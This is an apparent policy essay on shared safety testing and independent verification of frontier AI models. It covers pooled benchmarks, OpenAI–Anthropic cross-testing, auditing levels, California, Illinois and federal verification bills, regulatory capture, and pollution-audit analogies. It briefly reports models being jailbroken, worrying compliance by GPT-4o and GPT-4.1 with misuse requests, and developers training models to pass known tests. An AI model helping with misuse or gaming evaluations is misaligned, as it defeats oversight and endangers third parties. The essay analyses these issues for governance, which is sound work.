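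SecureBio had already used the fund's support to build the Virology Capabilities Test, which provides evidence on whether a model could help someone do dangerous work with viruses (the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*). As with a collecting society's database, most of the expense comes before anyone uses the test, because writing good questions takes expert virologists. After that, testing another model requires computing time and someone to check the answers.

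MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that began by measuring computing speed, shares tests in a similar way. Its AILuminate benchmark, launched in December 2024, grades chatbots on how they respond to hazardous prompts in 12 categories. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers can't train their models to pass.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All the models were already on the market, and OpenAI reached the Claude models through the public interface that customers use. Both companies switched off some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

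OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but easier to jailbreak than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to get a model to make up facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models declined less often and made up facts more often. A hospital and a novelist might prefer different behaviour, so a shared report would need to give each result separately instead of a single pass or fail.

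PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be as well aligned as its own models or better, but found worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users asked for help with misuse. OpenAI said some of Anthropic's tests were valuable because they covered situations that its own tests did not concentrate on, such as whether a model would act as a whistleblower.

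OpenAI acknowledged that the exercise had limits. It warned against strict comparisons because each company knew its own models better. Some tests were also too easy to separate the best models. For example, o3 and both Claude models got perfect scores on a test that asked a model to keep a password secret. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 by the time it published the results, so customers were already moving to a model the exercise had not covered.

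OpenAI recommended more standard tools to make another round easier. Just over a year later, the two companies were working with Google on something more permanent.

### Government testers, METR and a planned standards body

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test some models before release. Taxpayers fund this testing, and developers take part voluntarily. A White House executive order in June 2026 asked for voluntary access to certain frontier models, according to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models*. Both bodies have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. One government test can therefore benefit every later user of a model, even if those users never see a full report.

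METR, a research non-profit that tests how much AI models can do on their own, is a small-scale example of pooling because one group of specialists works with several developers and a government. It grew out of the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, which was already working with Anthropic, OpenAI and a British government taskforce in 2023.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a much larger body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under federal supervision. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body would update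 its tests perhaps every three months and eventually write its own, which developers would not see in advance. Industry would provide most of the funding.

OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). By then the plan no longer included federal supervision. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* said that the three companies would go ahead without the government and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) adds in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has yet set out what enforcement powers it would have.

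The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting accidents and accredit auditors. Its founders have not decided whether it would run tests itself, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. Some members of the working group doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex tests and want to add more. If the authority and CAISI tested the same models for the same dangers without accepting each other's results, the authority would add to the duplication.

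### A consortium of evaluators

Researchers proposed a common body well before the companies did. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international organisation that developers and outside evaluators would join. It would decide which tests mattered most, assign them to accredited evaluators and help coordinate the response when a test revealed a danger. The paper's main diagram compares a network of many separate links between developers, evaluators and regulators with one in which each has a single link to a central hub.

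The diagram supports the same argument as the contract count for music, but the paper's other complaints are more persuasive. Evaluators had trouble sharing what they knew, developers had reasons to prefer undemanding checks, and nobody was directing scarce effort towards the neglected risks. The paper lists six outside evaluators active in September 2023. Three worked on deception by AI models, two on cyberattacks, two on models that could copy themselves, and only one, the RAND Corporation, on biological risks.

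A hub could have asked one of the three deception teams to study biology instead. That would have been an improvement if the three were repeating the same work, but perhaps not if they were looking for deception in different ways. Few people had experience testing for deception in 2023, so three attempts may have been more useful than one. The proposal also treats limited diversity among evaluators as a problem, so the consortium would have had to cut duplication without making everyone use the same methods.

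### What an auditor can see now

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly available products. When a developer gives an assessor more access, it usually does so under a custom contract with secret terms, and it can influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor may publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also found that developers' own safety policies sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits.

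Brundage and colleagues use "audit" to mean checking a developer's safety claims and practices against a standard, with access to confidential information, which can include the inside of the model, training records, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. An audit would also cover models used only within the company, which a tester with a customer's account can't reach. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust.

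| AI Assurance Level | What the auditor does | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies largely on information from the company, mostly about one system | The best current practice, recommended for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
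| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and checks more claims directly | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Gathers enough evidence to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Several contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments or might sell them, including Apollo Research and METR, so they stand to gain from demand for audits. Even so, they describe current practice in their own field unfavourably. If the best audits now reach only AAL-1, then 20 organisations that share one audit will largely be sharing the developer's own account of itself, and pooling won't make that evidence any stronger.

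### Where the money would be saved

Suppose six developers each have to satisfy the same 20 parties, such as regulators, insurers and large customers. They need 6 × 20 = 120 agreements if they deal with each party separately, but only 6 + 20 = 26 if everyone deals through one body. If lawyers charge $20,000 for each agreement, using one body saves $1.88 million. In the music example, a society replaced a million contracts with 2,500.

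Repeated checks would cost far more than the agreements. If each of the 20 parties examines the main model of each of the six developers at $500,000 a time, the 120 checks cost $60 million. If one body examines each model once and all 20 parties accept its reports, the six checks cost $3 million. That saves $57 million, about 30 times the saving on lawyers.

The $500,000 figure is an assumption. For comparison, the AI Safety Fund's 11 latest grants average a little over $450,000, but they pay for research rather than for examining one model. Running an existing set of questions would cost much less, and an audit at AAL-2 could cost much more.

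The example also exaggerates the saving, because a sensible insurer would design its tests once and use them on all six models. If $200,000 of the $500,000 goes on designing tests and the other $300,000 on access, computing and expert time, each party would spend $200,000 + (6 × $300,000) = $2 million, and all 20 would spend $40 million. A shared body would spend $2 million. The saving drops to $38 million, which is still 95% of the total.

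A bigger doubt is whether all 20 parties would accept the same report. In the next table, each check costs $500,000, the simpler figure used earlier, and any party that rejects the shared reports is assumed to do its own six checks.

| Parties that accept the shared reports | Checks carried out | Total cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | $3 million | $57 million |
| 15 | 36 | $18 million | $42 million |
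| 10 | 66 | $33 million | $27 million |
| 5 | 96 | $48 million | $12 million |
| 1 | 120 | $60 million | None |

Some parties would have good reasons to refuse, because they need different information. Every radio station that buys a blanket licence gets the same permission, but an insurer wants to know how large the claims might be, a state whether the developer obeyed its law, and a bank whether the model will leak customers' data. A shared core with short additions for each party could meet these needs. If every party spent another $50,000 on its own questions about each model, the total would be $9 million, still far below $60 million.

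In practice, most of the 120 checks would never take place, because few banks or state agencies could carry one out. If only four of the 20 parties had the money and skill, they would spend $12 million on 24 checks. Shared reports would save $9 million of that and give the other 16 parties evidence they would otherwise lack. Brundage and colleagues expect this to matter most to organisations with little expertise of their own. I think this wider access to evidence is a better argument for pooling than the savings, although it wouldn't appear in anyone's accounts.

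Pooling would also free scarce evaluators for other work. If a check takes ten weeks of a specialist's time, 120 checks would occupy about 25 specialists for a year, while six would occupy just over one.

Sharing would also reduce the number of people who handle a developer's secrets. If each outside examination carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious leak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11% with 120 examinations and 0.6% with six. But a single body that kept all six developers' secrets in one place would attract spies, and one break-in could expose everything. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to selected auditors at the developer's offices, which would leave less for the body to store.

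None of these savings lasts long unless the work is repeated. A blanket licence extends to new songs, but an audit can't cover a model that doesn't exist yet. Brundage and colleagues warn that even a correct finding may become misleading within days or weeks as a developer changes its system. If each developer made four important changes a year and each change needed a full new check, the six shared checks would become 24, costing $12 million. Developers and their customers would be tempted to keep relying on the old report.

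### When everyone relies on the same check

Suppose a check misses a dangerous flaw 20% of the time. Two checkers whose mistakes are independent will both miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If everyone relies on one shared check, the miss rate stays at 20%, so a dangerous model is five times as likely to get through.

Checks by two organisations are not fully independent if both use the same test. For example, the standard test might be unable to detect ten out of 100 dangerous flaws, perhaps because they appear only after a model has worked on a task for several days and the test lasts an hour. If each checker catches 80 of the other 90, a single checker misses 20 flaws, ten because the test cannot detect them and ten through its own mistakes. Two checkers using the same test would both miss the ten undetectable flaws and about one of the others.

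| Flaws missed out of 100 | Separate methods, independent mistakes | Same standard test |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 20 | 20 |
| Two checkers | 4 | 11.1 |
| Three checkers | 0.8 | 10.1 |
| Ten checkers | Almost none | 10 |

When all the checkers use the same test, the third removes only one flaw in a hundred and the tenth removes almost none, because only a different test can find the remaining ten. The percentages are invented, and nobody has good measurements of how often AI evaluations miss dangerous flaws or how often different evaluators miss the same ones. The figures in the left-hand column are surely too optimistic, since evaluators read the same research and often train in the same places.

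The 2025 cross-tests show how a method can mislead. For one test, OpenAI replayed conversations in which human testers had tricked models into disobeying their instructions. The Claude models did well, which OpenAI said was expected because the conversations had targeted its own models. The Claude models might have had other weaknesses that those conversations didn't test. One of the jailbreaking tests made the Claude models look worse than they were, and they matched o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by the software that graded the answers. If 20 parties had used that grader, they would all have received the same wrong result, and their agreement would have seemed to confirm it.

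Separate buyers may also hire the same evaluator, in which case their checks aren't independent. In 2023 ARC was working with two developers and the British taskforce. If all three had asked it about the same danger, the same team would have produced all three reports and could have missed the same problems in each. Some of the 120 separate checks in the savings example would therefore have been copies too, and giving them up would reduce safety less than the simple multiplication suggests.

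A shared test gives developers something to train for, even if they don't intend to cheat. A company that knows which questions determine whether it may release a model will first fix the failures those questions reveal. Keeping the questions secret helps, which is why Hassabis wants the standards body to write its own, but not if the whole test measures the wrong thing. Under his plan, every frontier model offered in the United States would eventually have to pass the same assessment, so one mistake in it could let the same flaw through in all six developers' models at once. Six checkers using different methods might make as many mistakes in total, but they would be much less likely to make the same one at the same time.

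Common methods let customers compare developers, and they make it harder for a weak evaluator to conceal poor work by using a method that nobody else understands. Brundage and colleagues try to keep both benefits by standardising the steps of an audit and the layout of its report, while leaving auditors free to choose their methods and change what they examine when they find something unexpected.

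Pooling would save enough to pay for a second check of each model. Two shared checks of each model would cost $6 million, a tenth of the cost of 120 separate checks. The second check, which accounts for $3 million of that, would reduce missed flaws from 20 in 100 to about 11 if it repeated the first test, or to four if it used a different test whose mistakes were independent of the first's. Designing a different test would add to the cost, and the second team would have to do it without seeing the first team's questions or results.

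## What do the new laws on independent AI verification set up?

A second check with a different test helps only if the people running it are competent, and most buyers of a safety report couldn't judge their competence. In 2019, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, proposed a solution they called a regulatory market. The government decides what result it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Companies must hire one of these regulators but can choose which.

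Suppose a city wants fewer than one injury per million driverless taxi rides. One private regulator might inspect the cars' software, while another might ride in the cars and watch. The city can count injuries and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose customers cause too many, without needing to know which method is better.

Counting works less well for rare disasters. If a regulator's customers together have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there is a 95% chance that five years will pass without one and the regulator's record will look perfect. A government that licenses AI verifiers therefore also has to judge their methods, which requires some of the expertise it hoped to get from the market.

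Fathom, a non-profit, has promoted a version of this idea in legislation. It sponsored California's SB 813, according to the California Assembly's privacy committee (2026), and supports a similar federal bill.

### California's voluntary scheme

California legislators had tried several times to make AI companies hire auditors. An early draft of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier developers, would have required the largest developers to hire auditors every year, but the final law left this out. The Assembly committee found that, as of July 2026, the state had not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits. Business groups opposing another bill, AB 1405, gave one reason when they called the field of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and asked for recognised credentials, clear standards and penalties for misconduct before companies had to rely on auditors.

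SB 813 answers part of that objection by setting up a way to recognise qualified auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. The version before the Assembly in July went further. It would have created a seven-member commission to write two sets of standards, one for complying with state law and a tougher one for safety practices well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. Legislators removed the commission and both sets of standards before passing the bill, although GovBuddy's summary above the final text still describes the commission.

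The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Sen. Jerry McNerney's office announced in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The state's Government Operations Agency then has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for becoming an independent verification organisation (IVO). An auditor applying to become an IVO must describe its qualifications and its planned tests and methods. The agency will consider the auditor's expertise, how it handles conflicts of interest and whether it is free from the control of the companies it assesses. The agency doesn't examine models or decide how safe they must be.

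An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. For example, a developer could pay $500,000 for an assessment but could not add a $100,000 bonus for a favourable one. The developer could still hire a different IVO the next year.

The agency must also set up procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. It must consider conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records, weak cybersecurity and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence. Approving a model that later causes harm is not on the list, so to suspend or remove an IVO for that, the agency would have to treat it as evidence of incompetence or of a failure to follow standards.

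The agency must form working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards and write the criteria. The engineers know where tests fail, but they will also advise on the qualifications of the people who examine their employers. The agency must also report the groups' findings to the legislature, which gives outsiders some chance to see what the companies asked for.

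Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on any changes to its governance or funding that affect its independence. It does not have to report how many models it assessed or how many had serious problems, so the public might not learn whether it ever finds anything wrong.

An audit that follows a standard identified under SB 813 can also serve as evidence if someone sues the developer, but the law makes it "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. If a hospital sued because an AI agent had damaged its computer systems, the developer could show the court a favourable audit, and the hospital could reply that the auditor had never tested the model on the kind of task the agent was doing. Failing to meet one of the standards would not by itself make the developer liable.

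To limit duplicated work, SB 813 requires the agency to accept, where practicable, reports prepared for substantially similar requirements elsewhere if they also meet California's. This may be the most useful provision in SB 813 for a pooled assurance body. It could bring some of the savings from shared checks even if California and other governments never set up a joint body.

AB 1405, the intended companion to SB 813, would have created a registry of AI auditors. In July, SB 813 would still have taken effect only if AB 1405 became law. AB 1405 was then on the Senate Appropriations Committee's suspense file, which holds bills with significant costs until the committee decides which can proceed. The final version of SB 813 does not depend on AB 1405, so California can designate IVOs without the registry.

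### Other states

Connecticut opted for a pilot programme and Virginia for a study, with a report due on 1 November 2026.

Illinois legislators went further than California's by making audits compulsory. Their bill, SB 315, applies to large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay an outside auditor each year to check that they comply with the law. The auditor can see any material reasonably needed for the job, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and the governor had indicated he would sign it.

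California will decide who is qualified to audit but doesn't require an audit. Illinois does require one, but it relies on "generally accepted" auditing standards, which hardly exist yet for AI. Illinois will probably get its first reports sooner, but readers will find it harder to tell whether an auditor was careful.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill that Fathom supports would license verifiers and require the largest developers to hire one. It began as part of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which could have overridden several state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July, seven weeks after that draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to committee on 23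 July.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to companies that train models using more than a set amount of computing, which the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office gives as 10²⁶ operations. The requirements increase with the company's size, measured over the previous 36 months.

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main check |
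|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | No minimum | Publishes its own report on each new model |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Adds a yearly audit by an outside organisation |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Adds continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

The regulator, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let a small company train a dangerous model for $500 million, the company would escape both outside checks until Congress changed the law.

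The yearly audit checks whether a developer follows its own safety plan, while an IVO assesses whether the plan is good enough. If the plan calls for one hour of testing before each release, a developer that tests every model for an hour should pass the audit, but an IVO must decide whether an hour is enough. Brundage and colleagues are concerned that auditors often rely on a developer's account of itself. This concern applies to both auditors and IVOs, although the bill gives both access to unredacted records, staff and systems.

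An IVO would have to report its findings to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer couldn't soften the report before the government saw it. If the IVO submitted a report on 1 March, the developer would have until 15 March to explain how it planned to fix any problems. The IVO would then have a week to say whether the plan was good enough. By 31 March the developer would have to send the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

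A six-month-old report can be badly out of date, so the bill also requires an IVO to send a new one within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. An imminent catastrophic risk must be reported to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model's use. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment to see whether someone else reaches the same result. Without such an order, a model might be checked by only one IVO even if several are licensed, because each developer has to hire only one.

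### What happens to a bad verifier?

Fathom argues that the bill divides the work correctly. It sets one public standard but does not require a particular testing method. Verifiers can compete to develop better methods, and the government can take away a verifier's licence if its work proves inadequate.

Under the bill, the Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was misleading, if it stops following the plan, if it loses its independence from the AI industry or if its methods become obsolete. An IVO also loses its licence if a model it verified turns out not to control catastrophic risks well enough, unless the IVO had found the problem and recommended an adequate solution that the developer failed to carry out.

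This gives an IVO a good reason to put its doubts in writing. It might also give it a reason to recommend every precaution it can think of, so that it can blame the developer later. The Under Secretary would have to decide whether a warning that proved correct was specific enough to count or was just one item in a long list.

A licensed IVO would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. People could sue it only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, and they would have to prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. If the IVO had followed the rules, its conduct could not count as wilful misconduct. A company that lost $2 billion of property through an IVO's careless mistake would recover nothing from the IVO.

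Without some protection from liability, few organisations could afford to do this work. A verifier with $20 million in annual revenue can't insure itself against billions of dollars of damage. But solving this problem doesn't require almost complete immunity. Congress could instead cap damages at several years of the IVO's fees, so that a careless IVO would still have money at stake. Under the bill as introduced, it would have little to lose except its licence.

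The bill gives the job of policing licences to an Under Secretary's office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the position is created by a single line in the definitions. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on developers' safety plans and on licensing IVOs. Developers would then have up to a year to hire an IVO, starting when the first one with room for a client received its licence. If the rules took the full 180 days and that licence were issued the same day, a very large developer might not hire an IVO until about 18 months after the bill became law.

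The sponsors seem to have expected a shortage of verifiers. Their bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

### How safe is safe enough?

IVOs would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack. The risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of each.

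Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits and could cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. If the chance of disaster is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If the chance is one in 50, the expected loss is $200 billion and the model fails. But if its developer finds new uses that raise the expected benefits to $300 billion, the model passes without becoming any safer. It would fail in all three cases under a law that limited the chance of disaster to one in 10,000.

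The FRONTIER Act's test works more like a price than a safety threshold, because it lets a risk go ahead if somebody gains enough from it. A threshold would block the risk however large the gain. But the developer doesn't pay anyone for taking the risk. Its customers and shareholders would receive much of the $300 billion, while the disaster could fall on people who had never used the model.

Weighing benefits against risks allows a model that would probably save many more lives than it endangers. It also treats an accident that kills 60 people differently from a pandemic, while a single limit on the chance of any catastrophe would treat them alike. But nobody can estimate the benefits or the risks well, and a developer will usually know more than its IVO about a new model's commercial uses. Congress could set a maximum risk that no benefit could justify and let verifiers weigh benefits against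 risks below it.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made a related criticism that the bill lets developers decide whether the benefits of a high-risk model justify releasing it, when they have a strong incentive to say yes. The IVO can disagree, but the verification procedure doesn't require the developer to wait for its report before releasing a model. Developers would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire an IVO, give it access or publish its report, but getting a bad report is not a listed violation. The Secretary can stop a model only after finding that the danger is imminent.

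In September, ARI (2026) and other organisations asked Senate leaders to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards, and to require independent audits. The FRONTIER Act would provide independent assessments for the largest developers, but without a fixed standard, an IVO might tell a developer that a model is too dangerous and still be unable to stop its sale.

### The revised bill and its competitors

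Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The most important change is that the new version does not override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The July version would have stopped states from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The new version still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who led the July version, has not formally joined the new one, although Trahan says they are still talking.

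Letting states keep stronger laws protects the public if the federal law is weak, but it could also bring back the duplication that pooling is supposed to remove. If ten states copied Illinois, each might insist on its own audit of the same developers. The states should be able to share one report, because the July bill's list of required audit report contents matches the Illinois list almost item for item. The main difference is that Illinois auditors check compliance with the state's law, while federal auditors would check compliance with the developer's safety plan. A provision like California's, which directs officials to accept suitable reports prepared for others, would avoid most of the duplication without weakening any state's law.

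Two other bills give the government more control over releases. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also use IVOs, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. A developer would then have to pass verification to get permission to sell its model.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards. The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties. In Calabresi and Melamed's terms, it combines a ban on models that fail with a liability rule for harm caused by models that pass. This is sensible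 because even a good test will miss some dangers.

The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that would let the government limit how quickly a company's models improve. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the bills but criticise its timetable, because most of its measures would not start for 18 months. It would do the least to build up private verifiers, because the government would do the testing itself. This keeps developers from choosing and paying their examiners, but it works only if the government can hire enough experts.

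Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has set a much earlier deadline, giving frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. California's criteria may not appear until a year after that, and no federal licence for IVOs exists. The developers will therefore choose the first auditors before any public body has decided who is qualified. Those auditors could have a lasting influence, because California's agency must consider existing standards and best practices when it writes its criteria.

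### Is this a compulsory licence?

These verification schemes are structured much like the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which collects streaming royalties. The two differ more clearly in what the law requires of each company and what the company gets in return.

| Scheme | Who sets the standard? | Who picks the checker? | Who pays? | What does a pass earn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory streaming licence | Copyright Royalty Judges set the price | Nobody tests the service; an official picks the body that collects royalties | Streaming services | The right to use the song |
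| California's SB 813 | A state agency sets criteria for IVOs, which propose their own methods | The developer, if it wants a check | Usually the developer | Evidence to use in court |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The legislature | The developer | The developer | A published finding that it follows the law |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Congress sets a test of benefits against risks, and IVOs propose methods | The developer, from the licensed IVOs | The developer | A favourable published report |

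A streaming service that pays the royalty and files the right paperwork can use a song, even if the song is bad or its use would hurt the songwriter. An AI developer that pays for an assessment gets no such permission, and a safety law should be able to stop its model if the result is bad enough. MONITOR and SAFE would allow this before release. The July FRONTIER Act would allow it only for an imminent danger, and SB 813 would not allow it at all.

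If fines are the only penalty, a company can treat them as the price of breaking a safety rule. A penalty of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, which is less than 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year. Such a company might prefer to pay the fine and avoid the IVO. The FRONTIER Act prevents this by also letting the Attorney General ask a court to order the company to comply. Compulsory music licensing doesn't need such an order against a service that pays, because the law requires only payment.

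A law that protected developers from lawsuits once their models were certified would most resemble a compulsory licence. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm, which is an expected harm of $20 million a year. If certification cost $2 million and gave complete protection, the developer could pay that amount to impose the risk on other people, whether or not they agreed.

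Even then, the people at risk would be worse off than songwriters. Songwriters can't refuse the music licence, but they receive the royalty. The $2 million would go to the verifier, and anyone harmed by the model would receive nothing from either company.

SB 813 avoids this by making an audit only one piece of evidence. If injured people would otherwise win 60% of the time, the developer in the example expects to pay $12 million a year. If a favourable audit cut their chance of winning to 50%, the expected payment would fall to $10 million. The $2 million saved would about cover the audit, and the developer would still have a reason to make the model safer. It is unknown how much weight courts will give these audits, and a judge who treats them as close to proof could create much of the legal protection that California's legislators left out.

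## Would AI developers capture the bodies that check them?

Songwriters want a strong collecting society because it sells their rights and they share what it earns. Members of GEMA and SGAE disagreed about how to divide the money, but none of them wanted the society to collect less. A body that checks AI models would judge the companies that fund it. If it became better at finding dangers, those companies would have more problems to fix and face more delays and bad publicity.

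Developers would still have some reasons to want a credible body. A bank or an insurer would ignore reports from a body that passed every model, and a serious accident at one company could bring stricter laws for all of them. Each developer would probably want the body to be strict with its competitors and lenient with itself. Because the body has to apply the same standard to everyone, its members might settle on one they can all meet easily. The people whom an unsafe model could harm have no vote, so they couldn't stop this.

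### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on how payment affects a checker's honesty was run in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire outside auditors, who measure air and water pollution three times a year and report to the plant and the state's pollution board. Before the experiment, auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. A proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type, so some auditors were probably inventing at least part of their results.

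Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test new rules. They studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half of them to follow the new rules for two years.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random |
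| Who pays? | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who repeats the measurements? | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20%, unannounced |
| What does accuracy earn? | Nothing extra | In the second year, 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half of auditors and 35,000 or 40,000 for the rest |

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new rules cut that by 80%, to about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement came from the rules and not from switching to more honest firms.

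The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network, puts the fall at 28%. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

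Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The board's penalties probably explain why. When its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so in fewer than 10%. Honest reports changed what a plant did if its operators expected a penalty for a bad one. An AI verifier that reported accurately might still have no effect on safety if the office receiving its reports had no power to act.

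Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so they couldn't measure each rule's effect. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they had no random comparison to confirm it. They also explain why each rule might fail on its own. Auditors who earn more but face no rechecks can keep the extra money without reporting more accurately. If plants still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency will still attract customers.

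They roughly estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. Gujarat's pollution board approved the reforms in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the auditors nor the board's officials can choose who inspects a particular plant. But the experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

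### Industries that inspect themselves

A developers' consortium would be closer to Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry launched in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had fallen after several accidents, above all the one at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Members of the main trade association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. However, one of the association's board members called the programme a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress, and the association never expelled anyone for doing badly.

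King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies, using reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. It weighted emissions by toxicity and adjusted for each plant's size and type of product. Companies that polluted more than was typical for their type of business were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members. Some estimates suggested that members improved more slowly, but that result was no longer statistically significant after controlling for lasting differences between companies.

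The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half during those years, so a member could point to real progress and credit Responsible Care, even though companies outside the programme had done at least as well. King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen" because it made good and bad companies look alike. AI companies could get the same benefit by joining a consortium with no power to penalise them. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that more successful programmes often have outsiders check compliance, and that his work with Lenox had helped to change Responsible Care.

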